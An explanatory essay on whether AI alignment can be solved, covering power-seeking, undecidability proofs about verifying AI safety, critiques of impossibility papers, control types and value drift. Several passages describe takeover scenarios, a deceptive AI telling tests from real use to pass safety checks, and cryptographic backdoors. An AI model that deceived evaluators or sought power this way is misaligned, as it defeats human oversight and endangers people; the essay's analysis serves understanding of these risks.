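# Is the AI alignment problem solvable, and what should people do if it is not?

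## What it would mean for alignment to be unsolvable

AI alignment is the task of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) goals and dispositions that make its behavior safe and acceptable to people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes it roughly as making sure that artificial agents want what people want them to want. An agent here is a system that has goals and beliefs about the outside world and acts in whatever way it believes will serve those goals. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and people would not accept.

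Ordinary chatbots already raise the alignment problem, but the dispute over whether it can be solved is mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says such a system would surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability, among other areas. It predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods. Some writers go further, arguing that no method could ever make a superintelligence safe. A few conclude that human survival would then depend on the AI finding people useful or interesting.

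### Intelligence, goals and power

High intelligence does not by itself bring good goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for good plans works the same way whether the end is curing a disease or computing the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. On that second question, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an absolute separation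 of intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a fair objection to treating an AI's goals as random, but it offers people little comfort, since values that develop alongside an organism's intelligence serve that organism and need not include the welfare of another species.

Most goals also give a system reason to stay in existence and gather resources. A system built to compute decimals of pi, for example, will compute more of them if it stays switched on and has more computers. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, things an agent wants because they help with something else, and Bostrom calls them convergent because many different final goals lead to them. Even a modest final goal can have this effect. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on rechecking its count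 if it had no better use for them. Tarsney tested the idea formally by drawing an agent's utility function (the numbers that rank outcomes for it) at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and working out which options the agent would probably prefer. He found that power is a convergent goal on several definitions. In many situations, however, no such measure of power ranks all the agent's options, and the result then predicts little unless one already knows what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that worries people about superintelligence. Other philosophers, including Gallow and Thorstad, doubt that anyone has shown even this much, and Tarsney agrees with them that the earlier mathematical proofs assumed too much about the agent's goals and surroundings.

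### Four claims under one word

Neither idea makes alignment impossible. Together they explain why nobody can expect it to come free with intelligence, and why a failure could be dangerous. The word "unsolvable" adds a stronger claim, and it is often unclear which one. A headline such as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which ran above an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2026, fits any of the following:

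- Nobody can guarantee perfect alignment, in which an AI shares human values exactly and keeps them for good.
- Nobody can make a superintelligence even adequately safe.
- Nobody can check whether a given superintelligence is aligned.
- Nobody will align a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

If the claim about the deadline is true, alignment is unsolvable in practice, meaning that it is possible but people can't achieve it with the time, methods and institutions available. The claims about guarantees, safety and checking are usually stronger. If they are true, some form of alignment is unsolvable in principle, meaning that logic, mathematics or physics rules it out no matter how much time and effort people put in.

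Adequate safety can be achievable even when a guarantee is impossible. Engineers can't promise that an airliner will never crash, yet people still fly. In the opening essay (2025) of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets aside both "complete alignment", where an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection, and "permanent safety", where people are secure from their AIs forever. Carlsmith also explains why other writers have thought perfection necessary. They imagine a superintelligence that nobody can restrain or correct and that pushes its goals to the extreme, so that a small error in those goals leads to a future without value. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of this. Limits on what the AI can do might help, as might rules within its motives, such as a rule against lying, or a disposition to accept correction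 and shutdown.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that aligning a superintelligence may be similar to solving NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast method that solves these computing problems in every case, and researchers usually stop looking for one once they learn that a problem belongs to this class. They still develop methods that work reasonably well, because the problems matter in practice.

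Whether a safe superintelligence can be built and whether anyone can verify that it is safe are separate questions. Even if no training method could ever produce a safe superintelligence, a reliable test for safety might still exist. Every candidate would fail it, and a careful builder would know to stop. It is also possible that some method does produce a safe one, but that a deceptive AI would pass all the same tests. The builder would then be unable to tell that the system was safe, and would have no good grounds for switching it on. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that AI is uncontrollable, bases much of his argument on the claim that verification is impossible.

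Even if checking is impossible, someone may succeed before the deadline, through luck or through a sound method that nobody can show to be sound. A deadline can also make people fail at a problem they could otherwise solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers in the field, takes this view of alignment in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in 2022. Yudkowsky does not ask for proof or perfection, and would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. *AGI Ruin* does not call alignment impossible either. It says that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work.

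Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most of them used a fragile component called the sigmoid. Researchers then adopted the ReLU, which is easy to use and far simpler, since it outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Scientists usually get past such delays by trying again, but Yudkowsky fears that a failed attempt to align a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again.

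Other researchers dispute how much this matters. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He also concedes that researchers have so far worked "on easy mode", with models that were not yet really superhuman. So Leike and Yudkowsky agree that alignment is possible in principle, but disagree about whether people will get enough tries. Lessons from weaker systems can settle that disagreement only if they carry over to much stronger ones.

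### Solving, handling and avoiding

People could also escape harm without solving the problem. Carlsmith defines failure as a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. There are three ways to prevent this. People solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents, stay in control and can safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. They handle it if they build such agents and stay in control but can use them safely only within narrow limits, such as for mathematical research alone or in a very restrictive environment. They avoid it if they never build superintelligent agents.

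Avoiding the problem need not mean giving up all the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests that AIs which are not agents, AIs only somewhat better than humans, or enhanced human minds might provide many of them, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost. If they did not, the result would be what Carlsmith calls a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. The distinction between solving, avoiding and handling the problem matters to anyone who thinks alignment is impossible, because a proof that the problem cannot be solved would not show that it cannot be avoided. It may not rule out handling the problem either, depending on whether a system with unsafe values could be confined.

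Carlsmith's standard is also limited. An actor could meet it and still be too late, because a more reckless competitor had already let a dangerous AI loose.

Conitzer raises a different difficulty, about what would count as success. In the chapter, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow been able to align humans, and distinguishes humans who take good care of ants, as humans understand good care, from humans who do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts. Conitzer counts only the second as alignment, because people who talk about aligning AI usually expect to keep significant control over what happens.

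Conitzer tells the story through invented memoirs. In one, humans loyally build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants' colonies but never study disease, and a plague wipes out the ants. In another, humans who take satisfaction in killing anteaters breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies so they can spear them. In a third, humans who are allowed only to give the ants information cannot explain a fungus to them. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It is doubtful that this question has an answer, since understanding physics would make the ants into different creatures.

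The memoirs cast doubt on whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI as far above them as they are above ants. They are not evidence that people cannot build a safe AI, because Conitzer assumes throughout the chapter that each kind of alignment is technically feasible. The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap, and Conitzer considers several less extreme kinds of AI that researchers may have in mind. An AI that refused every human instruction might still look after people well by its own standards. People would then survive even though the AI was not aligned in Conitzer's sense.

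### The pessimist's argument

The reasoning that leads from unsolvable alignment to the advice that people should make themselves useful has five steps:

1. No method will give a superintelligence safe values.
2. Somebody will build one anyway.
3. It will be able to remove people.
4. Human survival will therefore depend on the AI's own reasons for keeping people.
5. The reason most likely to hold is that people are useful, in the sense that they serve some goal of the AI better than anything it could replace them with.

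For the rest of the argument to follow, step 1 has to mean that adequate safety is impossible or will come too late. It is much easier to defend the claim that an AI's values can't be guaranteed, but that claim is too weak, and so is the claim that they can't be checked. In either case, the AI may still be safe enough to live with.

Step 2 is a forecast about politics and industry. Yudkowsky points out that the necessary chips are everywhere and that knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He estimates that within two years of the first actor being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to do so. On this view, restraint by the big developers only delays catastrophe unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Yet Yudkowsky also co-wrote *The Problem*, which argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Someone can therefore be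 nearly certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone and still think that people can prevent it from being built.

For step 3, Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which form microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Nobody has demonstrated such machines, and the scenario rests on theoretical estimates of what nanotechnology could do. But the step does not depend on that route, or even on a single plot. Carlsmith notes that many AIs with different aims could go astray separately, fight and trade among themselves, and collectively end up with all the power. The step would fail if people managed to confine the AIs, and it is weaker for an AI only modestly better than humans than for one as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants.

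If the first three steps hold, step 4 is hard to reject, provided that "reasons" is read broadly enough. A misaligned AI might still care slightly about human welfare as one of its final goals. It might also spare people because of a bargain, or because other AIs would punish it for harming them.

Steps 1 to 4 do not establish step 5, which needs separate evidence that usefulness would outlast the other reasons. Elon Musk, for example, has put more weight on people being interesting to an AI. Bostrom warned early on against relying on instrumental reasons of any kind. A superintelligence with the goal of computing decimals of pi might cooperate with people because that served its goal, but if it later expected to compute more decimals by destroying them, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". A similar but milder claim than step 5 appears in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (Degroot,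 2026), a column arguing that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as the other way round.

Some people hold much of this position, but few hold all of it. One example is a commenter on Steven Byrnes's online post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). Byrnes argues that a superintelligence would be ruthless by default because it would get its abilities from searching for whatever actions fulfil its goals, whereas today's language models get theirs mostly from imitating humans. He allows that a technique nobody has yet invented might prevent this, but the commenter calls the alignment of superintelligent, learning, goal-seeking entities "flat out impossible". The best outcome the commenter can imagine is that an AI likes humans enough to keep them as pets. The AI would decide this, and humans would have as little control over the relationship as dogs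 have over theirs with us. The commenter guesses, without a calculation, that there is about a one in six chance of avoiding doom if someone builds a superintelligence, and that in nearly all of those cases humans live as pets.

The commenter accepts steps 1, 3 and 4 but not step 5, because owners mostly keep pets out of fondness, and a pet need not do any work. The commenter's advice is to leave superintelligence unbuilt, not to become a better pet. Failing that, the commenter would delay it, since even a few more years would be worth having, like a remission from terminal cancer. *Open letter to doomers* also describes alignment as impossible, "literally and completely", and calls for persuading as many people as it takes to stop the development of human-level AI. Both writers want people to resist step 2, though the commenter expects that people will probably build superintelligence anyway.

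## Proofs that alignment cannot be verified

The mathematical case that alignment is unsolvable in principle is mostly about checking whether an AI is safe. It comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer. The central result is that no single procedure can inspect every possible AI and correctly report whether it is safe. This result is beyond dispute, but it supports the first step of the pessimist's argument only if builders need such a procedure, or need complete certainty from whatever procedure they use instead.

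### The halting problem and the harm-checker

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Running the program cannot show that it will never stop, because a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow. Suppose there were a halting-checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker exists. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if, like this one, no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case.

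Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no general procedure can determine whether a program computes prime numbers, or whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what a program does. It does not cover features of the code itself, such as its length.

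One can prove the case of safety directly by turning a question about halting into a question about harm:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Build an agent that first runs M on w, cut off from the outside world, and then performs some forbidden act.
3. If M halts on w, the agent reaches its second stage and performs the act. If M runs forever, the agent never gets that far and does no harm.
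4. Give this agent to a harm-checker that works for all programs. The checker's verdict reveals whether M halts on w.
5. No algorithm can reveal that for every M and w, so no such harm-checker can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this argument against perfect containment, meaning a control program that lets an AI act if it will not harm humans and stops it if it will. Such a program would first have to determine whether the AI will harm humans, and it can't. To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Checking it would then be as hard as checking all programs at once.

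Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove the same thing about alignment. They assume a perfect "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can tell for every AI whether all its outputs would pass. They illustrate this with an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves that code. Hector Zenil and colleagues also start from an undecidability proof and use it to argue for rivalry between AIs.

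### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

These proofs rule out a checker that works on every program. But the builder of a superintelligence needs to check only one program, and can choose which one to build. Yampolskiy accepts this limitation in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, makes the same point at more length. It compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have proved far more complex programs correct, including an operating system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who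 are pessimistic about safe AI, add that no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, even though reliable calculators exist.

Single cases of an undecidable problem can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they halt. No algorithm can identify them for every size. When the paper came out, nobody had settled even the case of machines with five internal states, although the leading candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, had been found in 1989. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. Settling this case took 35 years, even though five-state machines are tiny.

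Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection about particular programs. They say that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. CSER replies that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less reassured, because language models with an external memory can already simulate any program. They want AI developers to show that highly intelligent systems can do without this ability.

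It may not be necessary to give up the ability to run any program. An ordinary computer has this ability, and its operating system can still keep a program out of files that it has no permission to open, whatever the program computes. A proof that this protection works only has to cover the permission mechanism. In the reduction above, the agent can always perform the forbidden act once M has halted. If the design blocks the act in every case, people can know that the agent is harmless without solving the halting problem, because it is harmless whether or not M halts. How much this helps with a superintelligence depends on whether people can list the acts that need blocking.

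A builder can also accept a checker that is sometimes too strict. The control program that Alfonseca and colleagues prove impossible would have to let every harmless AI run. A checker that approves only the systems it can prove safe will reject some harmless ones, but no theorem rules out its approvals always being right. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. They observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and they say computability theory can't settle whether such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

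### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues follow their impossibility proof with a way to build systems that provably have a desired property. A designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combines them only by operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to come from an AI's architecture, and think it is a mistake to train an arbitrary system and try to align it afterwards.

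One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The estimate should lie between 0 and 1, but training does not guarantee this. A final step that limits the output to that range does, whatever the rest of the network has learned. The judge can filter outputs in the same way. It checks each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default that the judge is certain to accept. This takes extra computing time and makes the system somewhat less useful.

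The filter works only if there is a finished output to examine. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to halt. A counter could end the run after a set number of steps, or a built-in parameter could push the network into a final state that it can't leave. They suggest allowing only about 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to study each one carefully. A designer could also make the penalty for running past the time limit larger than any reward the AI could earn.

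A fixed limit on an agent's steps makes its safety decidable, because the agent can read only a limited amount of input before its time runs out. A guarantee that the agent always halts is not enough. For example, an agent might receive a number n, run M for n steps, and perform the forbidden act if M has halted by then. This agent always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when M never halts, so deciding whether it is safe would require solving the halting problem.

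Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't make an AI aligned and only makes it decidable whether the AI is aligned. Their guarantee is also only as good as the judge, which they assume rather than provide. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time could approve a series of chemical orders that each look harmless but together supply the ingredients for a weapon.

### Decidable but out of reach

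A fixed network with bounded input and output is a finite function. In principle, one could write it out as a table with a row for every possible input and have the judge check each row. The problem is therefore decidable, but the table would be far too large to write out. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different inputs of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Melo and colleagues similarly note that every real computer has finite memory, so its behavior is decidable, but checking it by brute force would take a far bigger computer, which would then need checking as well.

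However, a proof can cover many inputs at once instead of going through the table. The cut-off step for the cat detector, for example, covers every picture. For networks made of ReLUs, one can also divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula and then check whole regions, though the number of regions can still be enormous. Whether verification is feasible therefore depends on how the builder designed the system and exactly what needs proving, not on the number of inputs alone.

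### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) tries to show that the obstacles are also insurmountable in practice. The paper presents five barriers, each supposedly enough to make alignment impossible, but later describes its results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

Yao defines an AI's policy as its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and its alignment error as the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. He assumes that the AI is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, that a higher error never means a lower risk, and that an AI counts as safe only if its safety is guaranteed for every possible input. He also assumes that society tolerates less error as AI becomes more powerful, so that the permitted error approaches zero as capability grows without limit. But a quantity can approach zero without reaching it, and the permitted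 error would still be positive at any actual level of capability.

This matters because most of the barriers depend on requiring zero error. Yao offers a theorem that any impossibility proved for zero error also holds for every positive error, but the proof contains a mistake. It treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the looser standard admits more, just as an interval around a point on a line has length although the point itself has none. Without the theorem, each barrier has to be judged separately.

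**Finding a safe policy.** A neural network's settings can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the points with safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line on paper takes up no area. The argument is that a small change in the parameters can always reduce a policy's safety margin to below the required level. This is true only of policies that barely meet the requirement. A policy with some margin to spare stays safe under any sufficiently small change, so it lies in a region of safe policies that has volume. Yao's own experiment also suggests this, since 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372 percent) had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm.

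Yao also argues that training would almost never pass through the safe region, and that searching a network with a million parameters would need around 2^1,000,000 samples. The first claim assumes that the region is extremely thin and that training isn't directed toward any goal. The second describes a blind search, but developers train networks, such as those that recognize cats, by measuring the error and reducing it step by step. This approach can work for any kind of safety that developers can measure.

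**Checking a policy.** Yao's argument about computation is better. It shows that checking a policy for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the NP-complete problems to which Conitzer compares alignment. A single unsafe input would prove that a policy is not perfectly safe, but finding one may take far too long. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and defines a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and checking this for formulas in general is known to be coNP-complete.

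If a formula with m variables fails, it may fail on only one of its 2^m possible inputs, so the proof works only when the permitted error is below 1 in 2^m. Yao expects society to demand an error of at most one in a billion from powerful systems. At that level the proof covers only formulas with up to 29 variables, which have at most about 540 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. As m grows, the range of permitted errors that the proof covers shrinks towards zero, so the one-in-a-billion standard falls outside it for larger formulas. This is the opposite of what Yao says, which is that the standard lies in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

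Random testing becomes an option once a small failure rate is acceptable. If 300 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, no matter how large the system is. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes around three billion tests without a failure, which is feasible for computers. The results are informative only if the tests resemble the situations the AI will meet in use and somebody can recognize an unsafe output. The AI must also be unable to distinguish tests from real use, but a deceptive AI might be able to tell them apart.

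Yao raises this last problem to defend looking at the worst case. A capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare situations that testers had missed, so a low average error would be little comfort. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, and it does not depend on the complexity theory. But it assumes that the AI is already misaligned, so it can't show that every AI will be.

Two further theorems in the paper are meant to cover alignment techniques in general. In one, Yao constructs an AI with a hidden cryptographic backdoor and claims that no technique can remove it. But this backdoor opens on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it less than one time in a thousand. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be a much more convincing example. The other theorem says that for any list of techniques, there is an AI that none of them can align. But the theorem doesn't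 require the result to be useful, so a technique could succeed every time by replacing the AI with a useless program that always gives a safe default answer.

**Learning from rare disasters.** Yao rightly says that a developer needs on the order of a million independent real-world samples to observe one one-in-a-million disaster, if the AI learns only from what happens to occur. But developers can also simulate disasters or teach general rules that cover them, as airlines prepare pilots for engine failures that most of them will never experience. Yao adds a result from learning theory that if a learner initially gives safe policies zero probability, no finite amount of data can raise that probability. But the zero comes from the flawed claim about measure. If a small error is allowed, acceptable policies can start with a positive probability, and evidence can raise it.

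**Storing the rules.** Yao argues that laws, taboos and other rules of conduct are too numerous and too arbitrary to fit into any feasible network, but measures neither the rules nor the networks. An AI could also look up a law when it needed one, and a cautious rule such as "if in doubt, ask" takes up very little space. Yao then points out that there are 65,536 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of four input bits. If only one of them is safe, the odds of picking it at random are poor and get worse extremely fast with more bits. This assumes that there is exactly one safe way to behave. Functions that add numbers correctly are just as rare by this count.

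**Training for capability.** Yao's last barrier is the claim that training an AI to be more capable usually makes it less safe, because training for capability rewards broad patterns and safety depends on sharp exceptions. The support for it is this intuition and a table of experiments, several of which found that larger models were no safer or made more errors. Such experiments can reveal weaknesses in particular training methods, but they cannot prove an impossibility, whether or not some error is allowed.

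Yao regards all five barriers as confirmations of the paper's "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for good behavior. But to teach the rules, they would need examples of every case, and to collect those examples, they would need the complete list of rules. This argument applies only to perfection, since learning systems often pick up rules that nobody has written down, though with some mistakes.

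Yao's calculation still shows why a very low error rate may not be safe enough. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. That would be intolerable if each failure were a catastrophe. Whether a failure is catastrophic depends on how much harm a single mistake can do, which engineers can influence with backups, delays and limits on what any one decision can set in motion.

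### Paradoxical orders and self-prediction

Yampolskiy demands certainty because of what is at stake. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that where human existence is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". He distinguishes four types of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
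- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has concluded that a workout would be beneficial.

Yampolskiy uses a relative of the liar paradox to argue that explicit control is incomplete, because an AI can't carry out the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order.

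The best reply is in a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), *Impossibility Results in AI*. They point out that the paradox affects only explicit control, and that it arises just as much when people give the order to another person or to themselves. They conclude that the other types of control need more research. A soldier who can't make sense of "Disobey!" can still follow an order to cease fire, and a car under implicit control could ask what the passenger meant.

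Yampolskiy has other arguments against the remaining types of control. He says that under delegated control, the AI would serve the wishes of some improved humanity of the future, and present people would be neither in charge nor safe. They would certainly not be in charge, but it is less clear why they would be unsafe, and Yampolskiy himself says that losing control need not mean existential risk. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But he accepts that trading some of an AI's capability for some control could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He also grants that one can fully verify a simple fixed program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. His case against building superintelligence therefore depends heavily on the demand for 100 percent certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise conclude that results from logic and computability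 rule out complete guarantees.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attempt something more ambitious in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They want to show that there can be no reliable safety test even for one particular AI, if it is intelligent enough. Their argument goes as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons in order to find out where they lead.
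2. A safety test for an AI would have to be simpler than the AI. A sufficiently intelligent AI could therefore run the test on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. Hence there can be no such test.

The authors concede that the argument does not affect predictions that are merely probable. People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But the authors reply that anyone who relies on probabilities with stakes this high should be able to prove how large the error might be, and that nobody can do this for the systems in question. They also think the good regulator theorem implies that any controller would have to be about as complex as the AI and might be just as dangerous. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy answer that the theorem describes the simplest of the optimal regulators, and that a regulator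 can be good enough without being optimal.

The first premise also has a problem. A chess program that always picks its move from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one. Its programmer can be certain of this without knowing which move it will choose, and so could the program if it understood its own design. Deliberation is unpredictable only among the options that the design leaves open. The argument may rule out a test that has to foresee how an unrestricted AI will weigh its reasons, but it doesn't rule out a proof that certain acts are never among an AI's options.

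### What machine-checked proofs change

So proofs about particular systems are possible, but they take a lot of work, and AI has recently become very good at this kind of work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing full confidence that it is correct.

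Computers checked the proof, so no person had to read every line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking programs written independently by other people also accepted the proof. Earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.

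The same methods work on software. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. AI that can produce millions of lines of correct proof could extend this to much larger programs, including the filters, locks and forced stops that might surround a powerful AI. It would not matter much whether the AI that wrote the proofs was trustworthy, because the checker would reject any proof with a false step, whether accidental or deliberate. This weakens the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that formal verification must remain limited to small and simple systems.

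Being good at finding proofs has no effect on the theorems of Turing and Rice, since there is still no algorithm that works for every program. It also doesn't help when there is no manageable proof to find. A network that developers trained without regard to verification may not have the desired property, or may have it for reasons too complicated for such a proof.

The larger difficulty is saying what the proof should establish. Before certifying Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked that it met four criteria, the first being that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. Human experts had carefully examined that statement, which predated the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows how much can depend on the details of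 a formal statement. Alpöge's release also covers a family of related functions, and in two of the statements about them, a single strict inequality excludes genuine exceptions. If it were "at least" instead of "greater than", the computer would be checking a different, false claim.

Nobody has written a comparable statement for "aligned". Alfonseca and colleagues represent harm by a command called HarmHumans(), and Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists. They can leave the definition open because an impossibility proof is meant to hold under any definition. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI is safe has to supply a definition that connects the signals leaving a computer with what happens to people.

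Engineers can state some properties precisely, such as that a program must send data only through a certain channel, or that it must stop within a thousand steps of receiving a signal. Proofs of such properties would help people confine an AI, which in Carlsmith's terms is a way of handling the alignment problem, but they would not show that the AI had safe values.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey also includes an impossibility result for an AI that tries to work out the missing definition by observing people. The same behavior fits many combinations of preferences and ways of planning, and even favoring the simplest explanation does not single out the right one. Someone who keeps smoking may enjoy it, or may want to stop and lack the willpower. To choose between these explanations, the AI needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation alone, and a proof checker cannot check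 whether those assumptions are true.

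## Whether safe values would last

Even if builders found a good definition of safety and switched on a superintelligence that met it, its values might change over time. This is called value drift, and it can happen through copying, learning, self-modification or competition. Some pessimists think drift would eventually undo any success at alignment, so even a perfect start would only delay disaster.

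A superintelligence with safe values would normally want to keep them, and would be very good at protecting them. An agent that lets its final goals change becomes less likely to achieve the goals it has now, so Bostrom counts protecting final goals as a convergent instrumental goal, like survival and gathering resources. Pessimists who think safe values would not last therefore have to explain why a superintelligence would fail to protect them.

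### Substrate-needs convergence

The most ambitious explanation comes from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, presents it in *The Control Problem* under the name substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that a system consists of. The argument is about what *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the subject, calls "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". These would learn, maintain themselves and make all their own parts, from the mine to the chip factory, without any help from people. The argument has five steps:

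1. Hardware wears out, so the machinery has to keep making new parts. It also keeps learning new code. Its population of parts and programs therefore changes all the time.
2. Machines need different conditions from living things. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and finished hardware can run in cold, dry, airless places. People need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives.
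3. Control works by feedback. An AI measures the world, simulates what will happen, compares the result with its values and makes corrections. Its sensors and computing power are limited, so it can track only a tiny share of the effects that its parts have on their surroundings.
4. Some of the untracked effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply. Those parts become more common, and so do their effects.
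5. The environment gradually shifts towards what machines need, until people can no longer survive in it.

The fourth step does not depend on what the AI wants. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers, which began as hair-like growths on small dinosaurs that had no plan to fly. Ellen also gives the example of toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat the rats and the parasite reaches its next host. Rats are far more capable than the parasite, but this doesn't protect them, and about 30 percent of humans carry it too. A machine civilization with friendly values might likewise ruin the planet through processes it had not noticed.

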